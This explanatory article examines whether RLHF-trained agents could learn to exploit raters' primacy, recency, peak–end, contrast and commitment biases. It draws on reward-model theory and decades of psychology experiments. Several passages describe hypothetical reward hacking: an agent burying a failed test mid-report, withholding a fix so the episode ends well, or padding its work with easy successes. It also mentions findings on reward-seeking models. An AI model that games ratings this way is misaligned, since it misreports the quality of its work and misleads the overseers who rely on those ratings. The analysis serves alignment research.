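# Agents that learn to exploit the order in which evaluators see their behaviour

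## How a rating of a whole episode becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of how the systems behave. Developers use it when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it, as with a robot's backflip, a chatbot's answer or a long piece of work by a software agent. A person scores the behaviour or picks the better of two attempts, and training then changes the system so that it earns better judgments.

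People's judgments of a sequence of actions depend partly on the order in which they see the actions. Training makes highly rated behaviour more likely, so an agent could in principle learn to earn high ratings by putting its actions in an order that raters favour, instead of by acting well. Whether that happens depends a good deal on how training uses a rating to change the agent.

### The training loop

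At each step, an agent receives an observation and takes an action. The rule that picks the action is its *policy*, which is usually a trained neural network. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of actions and results in one episode. A *segment* is a part of a trajectory that someone can view and judge separately.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the version of the loop that much later work copies. Three processes run at the same time. The policy produces trajectories. People watch pairs of segments cut from those trajectories and choose the one they prefer, or mark the two as equal or impossible to compare. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict those choices, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the reward model's output.

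The raters never train the policy directly because they are too slow. This kind of learning can take thousands of hours of experience, and in these experiments people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The reward model supplies the reward instead. If it has learned a quirk of the raters, that quirk affects the reward in every episode, including those nobody watched.

The clips in that study lasted one to two seconds, and raters answered the average query in three to five seconds. A one-second clip of a simulated robot has little room for an order of events. But earlier work by Riad Akrour and colleagues had people compare whole trajectories, and the whole episode is often the natural thing to judge when an agent does a long task. A *holistic rating* is one score for a whole episode, or one choice between two trajectories. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and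 Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) contrast a single reward at the end of a long trajectory with feedback on each step, which carries far more information about which steps were good. A plain comparison carries about one bit, however much thought went into it, and the rater's reactions to the opening, the ending and any mistakes in the middle are all combined in that bit.

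### The equal-weight sum

To get from a choice between two segments to a reward for each step, the reward model needs an assumption about how the rater chose. The usual assumption is that the rater gives every step a value and adds the values up, with each step counting the same, and then tends to pick the larger total. For segments $A$ and $B$, with $r(a_t)$ the value of step $t$ in $A$ and $r(b_t)$ the value of step $t$ in $B$:

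$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left[\sum_t r(a_t) - \sum_t r(b_t)\right]\right)}$$

The left side is the probability that the rater prefers $A$. The right side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, applied to the difference between the sums. Equal sums give 50%, a one-point lead for $A$ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

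Suppose one segment has three steps worth 1, 2 and 5, and a second has the same values in reverse. Both total 8, so the formula predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one can read their equation as modelling a person who is indifferent to when things happen within the segment, and add that estimating how raters actually weight time would also be reasonable.

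*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that tests training methods against simulated raters with human-like flaws, includes a "myopic" rater who remembers the end of a clip best. It multiplies the value of step $t$ in a segment of $H$ steps by $\gamma^{H-t}$, with $\gamma$ set to 0.9. The last step keeps its full value, and the first of ten steps counts 39% as much. In the three-step example, the totals become 7.61 for the segment that ends on the 5 and 6.85 for the one that opens with it. A rater who follows the logistic rule with those totals picks the strong ending 68% of the time, even though both segments contain the same step values. This rater is a modelling choice, and the 0.9 does not come from measurements of people.

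Bewley and Lecue (2022) also rely on the sum in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*. They explain in an appendix that this requires the rater to judge each step independently, then add up the judgments accurately and without weighting over the whole trajectory. They name two effects that could prevent this. If a person sees two trajectories one after the other, *anchoring* may pull the judgment of the later one towards the impression the earlier one left. If the trajectories are videos, the *peak–end rule* may apply, by which people remember an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. To reduce these effects, they showed short videos side by side, looped them endlessly and set no time limit, so that raters could review every part many times. They defend the sum as simple and mathematically convenient, but say it has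 no well-evidenced psychological validity.

It has stayed the default anyway. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes it as the most common preference model, appealing because it is simple and much research already builds on it. *SP3O* (2026) also says that most existing work uses it, but points out that people may prefer one of two segments with equal totals because of its last state and action. A few methods now model how timing affects the rater. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), which learns from the moments when a person steps in to correct an agent, tests a model in which the rater's perceived value of the behaviour rises to a peak and then falls until the correction. The paper cites the peak–end rule as its motivation.

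### Four ways order can move a judgment

An *order effect* is a change in judgment caused only by the order in which someone sees the same material. Four kinds matter here.

*Primacy* is extra weight given to what came first. A teacher who loves the first page of an essay forgives a muddle on page four that would have counted against an essay with a weaker start. *Recency* is extra weight given to what came last. A diner who enjoyed the meal but waited forty minutes for the bill goes home talking about the wait. The peak–end rule overlaps with recency, but it also gives weight to the most intense moment, wherever that falls. In a *contrast effect*, a thing looks better after something bad or worse after something good, as when an ordinary flat seems spacious to someone who has just viewed a tiny one. A *commitment effect* makes a person more likely to agree because they agreed earlier, or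 to repeat an earlier verdict. An editor who has approved an outline finds it harder to reject the chapter that follows it.

Shah and colleagues list primacy and recency among the documented human biases that could influence raters, along with others such as acquiescence, the tendency to agree. The list comes from general psychology, not from measurements of raters at work. It also does not show which effect is stronger when the two conflict, which matters because an agent that saved its best work for the end would gain nothing from raters who mostly remember beginnings. In laboratory and field experiments on people, the size and even the direction of these effects vary with the task.

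### From a biased rater to a rearranged trajectory

The hypothesis that agents learn to exploit order is a chain of four conditions. All of them have to hold.

1. Raters are sensitive to order, in a consistent direction.
2. The reward model learns this sensitivity.
3. The policy is free to reorder its work.
4. Training finds the order that pays.

Consistency among raters matters because a reward model fits many judgments at once. If half the raters overweight openings and half overweight endings, these biases mostly cancel, and the rest looks like noise.

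Whether a reward model can learn an order effect depends on its design. Suppose it scores each step from the current state and action alone and then adds up the scores. Shuffle the scored steps and the total stays put, so such a model cannot represent "this went last" as such. The raters' bias then turns into noise, or attaches itself to whatever kinds of step usually come last. (Some information about order can still get in through the state, since the state of a half-finished task differs from that of a finished one.)

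Other designs have no such limit. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, reject the equal-weight sum partly because raters see a segment as a sequence, so earlier events can influence the ratings of later ones. Their reward model scores each step using everything before it, and gives each step a weight that depends on the whole segment. They trained it on real human choices and used it to teach a simulated robot to find its way through mazes. Policies trained this way averaged 49 points, against 20 with the standard step-by-step reward model and 59 with the task's true reward. Memory helps in mazes for reasons unrelated to human bias, so the gain doesn't prove that these raters had order effects, but it does show that a reward model can learn history-dependent judgments from ordinary comparisons. However, Kim and colleagues train the policy on the step scores without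 the weights, so a recency bias stored only in the weights would not reach the agent.

Reward models for chatbots typically give one score to an entire response, and nothing in that arrangement forces them to treat its parts equally.

How much an agent can reorder its behaviour depends on the task. A robot has to pick up a cup before it can pour from it. A coding agent with six bugs to fix can often take them in any order, and it can nearly always choose where in its final report to mention any it failed to fix.

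That leaves the question of whether training finds the profitable order. A close analogue exists in research on sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to endorse what its user already believes even when the belief is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace a similar chain from biased raters to a biased reward model to a policy that drifts. Their central result covers any measurable trait of an output, so one can substitute "ends on its strongest segment" for "agrees with the user". Let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's outputs that have the trait. After idealised training, that share changes by

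$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over outputs with and without the trait, and $Z$ is its average over all outputs. The trait spreads if and only if $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$.

In an invented example, 10% of an agent's trajectories happen to end on their strongest segment, and the reward model scores these one point higher than the rest, with no other differences. Training lifts their share to 23% at $\beta = 1$ and to 69% at $\beta = 3$. If the starting share is zero, it stays at zero at any $\beta$ because the factor $p(1-p)$ is zero. Optimisation in this model amplifies existing variation and cannot create new behaviour. This is a weak safeguard for ordering, because an agent that has any choice about sequence will probably vary it by accident.

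According to the same paper, a majority preference for a trait is not enough to count as a "consistent direction", because the average reward may still not favour the trait. If raters mildly prefer it in most comparisons but strongly reject it in a few, the rejections can outweigh the preferences.

Shapira and colleagues also checked the mechanism on existing reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts that contained a user's mistake, the reward model gave agreement a higher average score than correction. They then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This suggests that selecting for a reward model's score does amplify the behaviour it rewards, at least for a trait visible in a single answer. An ordering habit spread over a long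 episode is harder to reinforce, because one score at the end gives the training algorithm little information about which of a hundred choices affected it. The sycophancy result also cannot show that reward models give higher scores to any particular order.

An agent can learn to exploit order without intending to, and without knowing that raters exist or that their memories are uneven. Some orders happen to score higher, and training makes them more common. Shah and colleagues describe the same process with length. Reward models learn to score longer responses higher, perhaps because informative answers tend to be long or because tired raters fall back on "longer is better", and the agent then learns to exploit the correlation. Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning can also increase deliberate *reward-seeking*, in which a model may act against its developers'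 intentions when it believes that this earns more reward. A reward-seeking agent that understands its raters well might find the higher-scoring orders faster.

### Exploitation and good ordering

Choosing a good order is often part of doing the work well. Testing software before deploying it is better than testing it afterwards, even if the two episodes contain the same actions. Putting the main result at the top of a report helps a busy reader. An agent that learned these habits from human ratings would have learned what the raters were trying to teach.

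Exploitation means an ordering that raises the rating without raising *true quality*, which is how good the behaviour is by the standard the rating was meant to measure. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a theoretical study of raters who see only part of what an agent does, names two forms of this problem. In *deceptive inflation*, a policy appears to earn more reward than it does. In *overjustification*, it gives up real reward to look good. Both can also occur when a rater sees everything but weighs it unevenly. An agent that mentions a failed test in the middle of a long, cheerful report shows deceptive inflation. An agent that finds the fix for a serious fault early, but holds it back so that the episode ends with a success, shows overjustification.

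It can be hard to tell from ratings alone whether a rater is biased towards the end of a segment, because caring about how it ends is often sound judgment. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall and the clip stops before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape loses points within its clip, so the equal-weight sum favours the car that is about to crash. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would rightly prefer the other clip. They propose that raters respond to *regret*, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available decisions. In a simple grid world, this model predicted people's choices better than the sum did. Someone who fitted only a recency weight to such choices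 might mistake reasonable concern about what happens next for a bias.

That defence is weaker for complete episodes. A clip's final state matters because of what comes after it, but nothing counts after an episode ends. Knox and colleagues note that the regret model reduces to the plain sum of rewards when two segments start from the same state, end in terminal states and involve no chance. If a rater of finished, comparable episodes still gives the last few steps extra weight, foresight does not explain that habit. Showing that an agent exploits the habit still requires a measure of true quality that does not come from the same rater, such as a hidden test suite or a count of the faults left in the code.

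## Laboratory experiments on first impressions, last impressions and remembered experience

An agent can exploit the order in which raters see its work only if that order biases their judgments in a consistent direction. Psychologists have tested for such a bias since the 1920s, mostly with short material or experiences, such as lists of adjectives, summaries of court cases, or a minute with one hand in cold water. They often find one, but in some experiments the beginning has more influence and in others the end does, and quite small changes in procedure can reverse the result.

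### The same adjectives in two orders

The best-known evidence for primacy comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch's *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946). Asch read 34 people a description of someone as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, and read another 24 the same words in reverse. Most of the first group pictured an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second pictured a "problem", someone whose difficulties got in the way of his abilities. People also tended to interpret "impulsive" and "critical" as virtues when the list began with "intelligent" and as faults when it began with "envious".

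Different people heard each order, so Asch also read both lists to a new group of 24, starting with the list that began with "envious" and then reading the one that began with "intelligent". Fourteen said their impression had changed, and ten said it had not. Some of those ten said they had waited to hear the whole list before forming an impression, which suggests that a rater who can wait to judge may avoid the effect.

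Asch thought that the first words set a direction and that listeners then fitted the later words to it. On this account, a word's position matters less than how its meaning affects the way listeners understand the words that follow. He tried a second list, in which every trait was favourable except "evasive", which came either first or last. Listeners still tended to form a better impression when "evasive" came last, but the result was less clear, because some ignored the word or pushed it into the background, while others said it undid their impression and forced them to form a new one. Evaluators could presumably react in either way to a failure at the end of a long, successful episode.

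In another variation, 52 people heard the first three adjectives as a description of one person and the last three as a description of someone else. Asch then told them that both lists described the same man. Thirty-two had trouble combining the two halves, compared with nine of 24 people who had heard all six words together. Judging the halves separately had kept the good adjectives from making the bad ones seem less bad, but Asch thought it also exaggerated the difference between the halves.

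### Two sides of a case

Frederick Lund reported primacy in persuasion even earlier. In 1925 he gave college students a document arguing one side of a controversial issue, followed by a document arguing the other. Whichever they read first had more influence. Researchers generally accepted this "law of primacy" until 1950, when Cromwell found the opposite. By the late 1950s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many studies had found primacy, others had found recency and some had found neither.

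Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed in 1959 that timing could account for much of this disagreement. According to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, they edited the transcript of a damages suit over a defective vaporizer into two long blocks, one with the plaintiff's material and one with the defendant's. They then included either no delay or a week's delay between the blocks, and likewise between the second block and the judgment.

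| | Judgment at once | Judgment a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No gap between the two sides | No order effect | Primacy |
| A week between the two sides | Recency | No order effect |

The experiment's reasoning drew on research showing that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. When a week separates the two sides and people judge right after the second, the first has faded and the second is fresh, so the second has the advantage. After another week, both memories are about equally faint. When the sides come back to back, the first can interfere with how people process the second, giving the first an advantage that shows once the second is no longer fresh. This account is probably incomplete, because Miller and Campbell also measured how much people remembered, and those differences did not explain the changes in attitude.

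Someone who rates an agent right after watching it work all day is closest to the condition in the table that showed a recency effect, because the ending is only minutes old when hours have passed since the opening. If the same person waits a week to give the rating, the ending's advantage should shrink.

### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model in 1992 that tries to predict the direction of an order effect in advance. In this model a person holds an opinion between 0 and 1 and adjusts it after each piece of evidence:

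$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[s(x_k) - R]$$

$S_k$ is the opinion after item $k$, $s(x_k)$ is the value the person gives to that item, and $R$ is the reference point that separates good evidence from bad. The weight $w_k$ is proportional to the previous opinion, $S_{k-1}$, for bad evidence and to $1 - S_{k-1}$ for good evidence. The higher the opinion, the more bad evidence lowers it and the less good evidence raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, describe the larger drop from a higher opinion as a contrast or surprise effect.

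In this example, a person starts at 0.5, with $R = 0$ and both proportionality constants equal to 1. One item is worth +0.5 and another −0.5.

- **Good, then bad.** The good item has a weight of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the opinion rises by 0.25 to 0.75. The bad item then has a weight of 0.75 and takes off 0.375. The final opinion is 0.375.
- **Bad, then good.** The bad item has a weight of 0.5, so the opinion falls to 0.25. The good item then has a weight of 0.75 and adds 0.375. The final opinion is 0.625.

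The same two items leave the person mildly against in one order and mildly in favour in the other. The gap of 0.25 does not depend on the starting point. Let $g$ be the strength of the good item and $b$ the strength of the bad one. A good item closes a fraction $g$ of the distance between the current opinion and 1, and a bad item removes a fraction $b$ of the current opinion. From a starting opinion $S_0$, the two orders end at

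$$\text{good, then bad: } (1-b)\,[S_0 + g(1-S_0)]$$

$$\text{bad, then good: } (1-b)S_0 + g\,[1-(1-b)S_0]$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves $gb$. This gap is 0.25 when both items have strength 0.5, and 0.04 when both have strength 0.2. If both items are good, each closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, so their order makes no difference. In this form, the model predicts recency for a mixed record and no order effect for a consistent one, so an agent whose episode contains only successes could not gain by rearranging them.

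That arithmetic describes *step-by-step* judgment, in which people update their opinion after every item. In *end-of-sequence* judgment they give one opinion after the last item. Hogarth and Einhorn thought that, when the series is short and the items are simple, people who judge this way anchor on the first item and then make a single adjustment for all the rest, which produces primacy. When the items are complex, combining them at the end takes too much memory, so people update as they go even if nobody asks them to, and the model predicts recency in both modes. In a long series people become less sensitive to each new item, which pushes both modes towards primacy. Hogarth and Einhorn counted roughly two to twelve items as short and 17 or more as long.

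### How the predictions fared

Experiments have largely supported the prediction about mixed and consistent evidence. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990) tested it on auditors in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*. Consistent evidence produced no order effect, and mixed evidence produced recency that depended on how the auditors gave their judgments. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) also reports recency for mixed evidence. The effect was larger when the items were further apart in value, as one would expect if the gap grows with the strength of both items, and it persisted despite training meant to help participants with the task.

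Practice with feedback did not remove order effects either. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), people learned over many trials to classify aircraft as hostile or commercial from two uncertain clues, the plane's route and its identification. Although they saw how often each clue went with each kind of plane, the order of the clues still influenced their beliefs. The results of the three experiments generally agreed with the model.

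The prediction of primacy for long material is less well supported. Pinsker (2007) expected primacy when people received a long series of financial information, but found recency. Because an agent's episode may contain hundreds of actions, this prediction would be the most useful one here if it were reliable.

The predictions about response mode have not always held either. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. One group judged the probability of guilt after every piece, and its average final judgment was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence came last. The other group judged only after each complete set of four, and the order made no reliable difference. Hogarth and Einhorn would have predicted recency in both groups, because legal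 evidence is complex.

Qiao and Lagnado then had 93 new participants judge the first set piece by piece and the second set all at once. The final averages were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference that chance could easily produce. So the recency in the first study seems to have come from rating the late items one at a time. Their preferred explanation for the other group is that people who read a whole set try to build a coherent story from it, and a story depends less on which side spoke last. (This group still gave two judgments, one after each set, so it is not quite the same as a single rating of a whole episode.)

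Smith, Greenlees and Manley (2009), by contrast, found a primacy effect in judgements of sports skill. They showed people a video of an ultimate Frisbee player performing a series of skills, ordered either from best to worst or from worst to best. Viewers who rated the player at the end of the video showed primacy, whether they answered at once or after a delay. So did viewers who gave an overall rating after each skill but left the more specific ratings until the end. Viewers who rated everything after every skill were the only group without an order effect.

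Frequent ratings thus created an order effect in the court case and removed one in the sports video. The belief-adjustment model does not explain this difference, since it predicts recency for step-by-step judgment in both. The difference in tasks might matter. A juror hears evidence for and against a single claim, whereas a viewer of the sports video sees repeated samples of one person's ability, and a good early sample can influence how the viewer judges the rest, much as "intelligent" did for Asch's listeners. Watching an agent work seems closer to watching the sports video, while reading its report, with arguments for and against the quality of the work, may be closer to hearing the trial.

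### Remembered pain

Raters form beliefs about an agent, but they also sit through its episodes, and their ratings may partly reflect how that felt. *The Effects of Interaction Sequencing on User Experience and Preference* (Cockburn, Quinn and Gutwin, 2017) reviews much of the research on remembered experience, which deals with this kind of judgment, and adds two experiments.

The most famous study is a cold-water experiment that Daniel Kahneman and colleagues published in 1993. In the short trial, participants held a hand in water at 14°C for one minute. The long trial repeated that minute and added 30 seconds, during which the experimenters warmed the water to 15°C, which is still unpleasant, without telling the participants. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, about 69% chose the long one. They knew it had lasted longer, but they remembered it as less uncomfortable overall.

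The equal-weight sum that most reward models assume cannot produce this choice. The long trial contains all the discomfort of the short one plus half a minute more, so its total is worse. Participants noticed their discomfort as it changed. They reported it from moment to moment on a dial, and for most of them it dropped clearly in the last 30 seconds.

Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in a 1996 observational study of patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Patients' memories of the procedure reflected the worst pain and the pain at the end, but were unrelated to its duration, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes. A randomised trial of 682 patients in 2003 tested the effect of changing the ending. For half of the patients, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but not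 very painful. Those patients remembered the whole examination as about 10% less unpleasant than the other patients did.

A better memory of an examination is worth something in itself to a patient, especially if it makes them willing to return for the next one. This is harder to say of an agent's work. If a coding agent gets a higher rating by adding some easy, successful steps after a painful debugging session, the code is no better than before.

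A 2022 meta-analysis by Balca Alaybek and colleagues generally supports the peak–end rule. In it, the peak and the end correlated at about 0.58 with people's overall evaluations, while duration had almost no relation to them. But the average of all the moments predicted the evaluations about as well. In most experiences, the average rises with the peak and the end, so the correlation does not show that people ignore the other moments. The cold-water experiment and the colonoscopy trial are stronger evidence because the researchers changed only how the experience ended.

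Some other experiments reviewed by Cockburn and colleagues found weaker or partial versions of the rule. People remembered longer unpleasant sounds as worse, although adding a quieter stretch at the end still improved the memory. Diners preferred meals whose courses got better, but neither the best course nor the last had a reliable influence of its own. With simulated sequences of payments, the effect appeared when a second task distracted participants, but not when they concentrated on the payments. This result may matter for evaluating agents, because some raters work for hours and presumably do not concentrate throughout.

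### Endings in ordinary computer tasks

Using software is rarely as vivid as holding a hand in cold water, and most earlier tests of the peak–end rule with computer tasks had not supported it. Cockburn and colleagues count one success in three conditions where people filled in forms with sliders, and one in eight where they played computer games.

In their own experiments, participants dragged a small square onto a target with a mouse. In the good trials, the square snapped into place. In the bad ones, it snapped to the wrong position, and the participant had to drop it, hold down a key and pick it up again. Everyone completed two series that contained the same trials in different orders and then chose which series they would rather repeat.

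The first experiment had 46 participants. Twenty-nine (63%) preferred the series with the good trials at the end to the one with the good trials at the start. The same number preferred the bad trials at the start rather than at the end. Both results favour recency, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time if people chose at random (p = 0.1).

In the second experiment, with 73 people, Cockburn and colleagues made the bad trials more annoying and replaced the mixed trials around them with uniform neutral ones. They also added series with the good or bad trials in the middle, to test openings and endings separately. They placed four good or bad trials among twelve neutral ones.

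| Comparison | Share choosing the first option | Clearly different from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Good end over good start | 68% | Yes, narrowly |
| Good end over good middle | 81% | Yes |
| Good start over good middle | 51% | No |
| Bad start over bad end | 74% | Yes |
| Bad middle over bad end | 60% | No |
| Bad middle over bad start | 37% | No |

Three of the four comparisons that tested endings came out as expected, but neither of the two that isolated openings showed primacy. If anything, people disliked a bad middle more than a bad start. Cockburn and colleagues suspect the series were so short that the middle blurred into the end.

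They give the larger sample as one reason for the clearer results, but it doesn't really explain them. Half the participants saw only the good trials and half only the bad ones, so each choice in the table comes from 37 or 35 people, fewer than the 46 in the first experiment. The stronger annoyance is a better explanation, at least for the bad trials. For the good trials, 68% is hardly different from the earlier 63%, and the result would have missed the usual threshold for significance if one of the 37 people had chosen differently. The 81% preference for a good end over a good middle is much firmer.

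When the series with the good ending came second, 94% of people chose it over the series with the good start, but only 42% did when it came first. Each series took about 24 seconds, so most of the advantage of a good ending had gone after another half-minute of dragging squares. These percentages come from fewer than 20 people each, and order made no such difference when people chose between a bad start and a bad end. Still, if the pattern holds for raters who watch two episodes one after the other, the ending of the second episode will count for much more than the ending of the first. An agent cannot usually control which place its episode gets. If developers randomise the places, chance will determine some of the reward for a good ending.

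### What decides the direction

The wording of a question can determine whether early or late behaviour influences evaluators more. In a 2006 study by Gal Zauberman and colleagues, which Cockburn and colleagues also describe, people watched a moving display of a job applicant's right and wrong answers to 30 test questions. Some applicants started well and got worse, and others improved. The early answers most influenced participants' judgements of how many answers had been correct, while the late ones most influenced how satisfied they were with the applicant. A developer who asks raters "How satisfied are you with this episode?" might therefore train an agent to finish strongly, while asking "How much of this did it get right?" might reward a strong start.

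Prior knowledge of a subject can also affect whether the first or the last argument is more persuasive. In 1961 Robert Lana gave people a long talk, a short talk or no talk about an unfamiliar topic, and had them hear arguments on both sides twelve days later. People who had heard the long talk sided more with whichever argument came first, while those who had heard no talk sided more with the last.

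The rater's willingness to think hard can also affect whether first or last impressions dominate, depending on how the material is divided. Petty, Tormala and colleagues (2001) had people read arguments for and against an exam policy. When the arguments came in distinct chunks, people who enjoy effortful thinking showed primacy and people who don't showed recency. When the arguments ran together, each group showed the opposite effect. Cutting an episode into segments could likewise reverse a rater's bias instead of removing it.

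The effect of order may even differ for good and bad events. Garnefeld and Steinhoff (2013) had people read daily descriptions of an imaginary five-day hotel stay in which one day was especially good or bad. A bad day lowered satisfaction more when it came at the end of the stay than at the beginning, but a good day raised it more at the beginning. Cockburn and colleagues found no such advantage for a good start. If the hotel pattern applied to people evaluating agents, an agent would benefit most from putting its best work first and its worst work somewhere before the end.

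No single variable determines whether first or last impressions carry more weight. A delay between the material and the judgment tends to weaken recency, and rating mixed evidence item by item often produces it, though not in the Frisbee study. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a meta-analysis concerned mainly with intelligence analysts, concludes that the amount of information, its type, how much people rely on recall and whether they are accountable for their judgments probably all matter. One ordering trick is therefore unlikely to work on every group of raters. A particular group could still be vulnerable, because a developer usually gives all its raters the same instructions, interface and question, which could push them in the same direction.

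### Experts and long work

Most participants in these studies were students or online volunteers judging something outside their profession. Research on accountants gives some idea of how expertise affects order effects. Pietsch and Messier (2017) review studies of auditing, tax and financial accounting and find that they generally confirm recency, but that several variables outside the belief-adjustment model can weaken it. Experience could be one of these variables, since *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994) reports that audit experience reduced the recency effect in individual judgments.

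In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts asked tax professionals to judge tax treatments on which the law was ambiguous, and varied both the order of the information and what the client wanted. The order influenced only the experienced professionals, and the client's wishes influenced only the inexperienced ones. Expertise may have protected the experienced professionals against the client's influence but not against order effects, so hiring senior engineers to rate a coding agent would not necessarily prevent the agent from exploiting order.

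Dates on evidence seem to reduce recency effects, but only when the evidence is presented out of chronological order. In *"Order Effects" Revisited*, auditors used a mixture of good and bad evidence to assess whether a company could stay in business. They showed recency when the evidence had no dates. When the evidence was dated but presented out of order, they took the real chronology into account and the effect shrank significantly. When dated evidence was presented in its true order, recency was about as strong as it was without dates. An agent's log normally has a time on every entry, but this doesn't help a reviewer who reads the log from top to bottom, because the events are already in order.

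The length of the work is a bigger obstacle to applying these results. Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, note that earlier experiments on order effects in judgments of cause and effect all lasted minutes, although people usually learn such things over days or weeks. They used phones to show 186 people 24 observations of whether a medicine caused a side effect, once within a few minutes and once over 24 days. The medicine's effect grew or shrank halfway through, and people were able to notice the change.

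Rottman and Zhang also describe three experiments in which Mack and colleagues sent people one word an hour and asked them to recall the list at the end of the day. People still remembered the first words better than the middle ones, but the usual advantage for the last words was small and not reliable. Other studies of everyday memory find recency over long periods, for example in people's memory of where they parked over the previous twelve working days. These results leave open whether a recency weight measured on one-minute videos is too large for a day's work or about right.

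Repeated ratings can also be ambiguous. Rottman and Zhang note that someone who hears the same question several times may take it to mean "since I last asked you". An interval rating that drops sharply after a mistake could then be an accurate score for the latest segment, even though it would look like an overreaction if read as a score for the whole episode so far. To separate the two interpretations, they asked some questions about the medicine in general and one about the average over all 24 days. Researchers who collect interval ratings of agents would have to be just as explicit about what each rating covers.

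Laboratory participants also rarely get to look back. Those in the cold-water experiment could not replay the first minute, and those in Rottman and Zhang's study could not check what had happened on an earlier day. A code reviewer can scroll up, rerun the tests and compare versions of a file, which should weaken any bias that comes from forgetting. Being able to look back would do less against the bias Asch described, in which an early impression changes how people interpret later evidence, because a reviewer who already trusts the agent may see no reason to check.

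The items in these experiments are mostly independent. Reading "envious" doesn't help a participant judge whether "intelligent" was accurate, and the last square a participant drags gives no information about the first. But in long work such as a software project, the final test run depends on almost everything that came before it, so a reviewer may be right to give it more weight than the first commit.

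## Experiments and field records on contrast and commitment

An agent that works in stages for the same reviewer has some control over what the reviewer has already seen and approved. It could exploit a contrast effect by producing a clumsy first draft so that the second looks good by comparison. It could also exploit a commitment effect by getting a plan approved early, so that the reviewer is reluctant to reject the work that follows. Researchers have looked for such effects among professionals including gymnastics judges, asylum judges, baseball umpires and managers. They have found that the previous case slightly affects how the next one is judged in several professions, but there is much less evidence that approving something early makes an expert rate it higher later.

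### When a neighbour pushes a judgment away or pulls it closer

A good performance can make the next one look worse, which psychologists call *contrast*, or better, which they call *assimilation*. In *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects*, Bless and Schwarz (2010) explain both effects with one model. A person judging something forms a mental picture of it and another of a standard to compare it with. Whatever is on the person's mind can become part of either picture. Something good raises the judgment if it becomes part of the picture of the thing being judged, and lowers the judgment if it becomes part of the standard.

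In 1992 the same two psychologists produced both effects with the same material. People who had just thought about politicians involved in scandals trusted politicians in general less, because the scandals were now part of their picture of politicians. But they trusted other individual politicians more, because those politicians looked honest by comparison.

By this logic, a deliberately bad start is a poor strategy for an agent that gets one rating for a whole episode, because it directly lowers that rating. Contrast could help the agent more if the rater scores each segment separately, because the rater can then judge the second segment against the first. But the agent would still lose points on the first segment, so it would benefit overall only if it gained more than that on later ones.

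Bless and Schwarz also describe how people avoid telling a listener the same thing twice, so someone who has reported on one part may leave it out when the same listener asks about the whole. This could distort a final rating when raters have already given interval ratings. A rater who has just given a disastrous segment a low score might take "How was the episode?" to mean the rest of the episode.

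Whether a judge's rating of one item moves towards or away from a neighbouring item seems to depend partly on whether the judge looks for similarities or differences. In *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, Haar (2004) had people grade two students' exams, one after the other. The first exam was either good or bad. Before grading, participants did a supposedly unrelated task that led them to look for either similarities or differences. Those looking for similarities tended to move the second grade towards the first (assimilation), and those looking for differences tended to move it away (contrast). Across three experiments, assimilation was stronger than contrast. Mussweiler, in *'Everything is relative'*, attributes the effect of looking for similarities or differences to selective search, in which judges mostly find evidence of whichever one they are checking for.

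The segments of one episode come from the same agent and usually serve the same task, so a rater may well look for similarities. If so, good work would make the work around it look better, and an agent would have no reason to place bad work next to it.

### Scores for gymnasts and divers

In *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006) tested whether one gymnast's performance affects the next gymnast's score, using scores from the 2004 Olympic Games and laboratory experiments with students and experienced gymnastics judges. It did, and the direction of the effect depended on how similar the two gymnasts seemed. In one experiment, also described by Medical Xpress (2017), they varied the apparent similarity by telling participants that the two gymnasts came from the same country or from different ones. In the Olympic data, gymnasts tended to score higher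 after a high-scoring predecessor.

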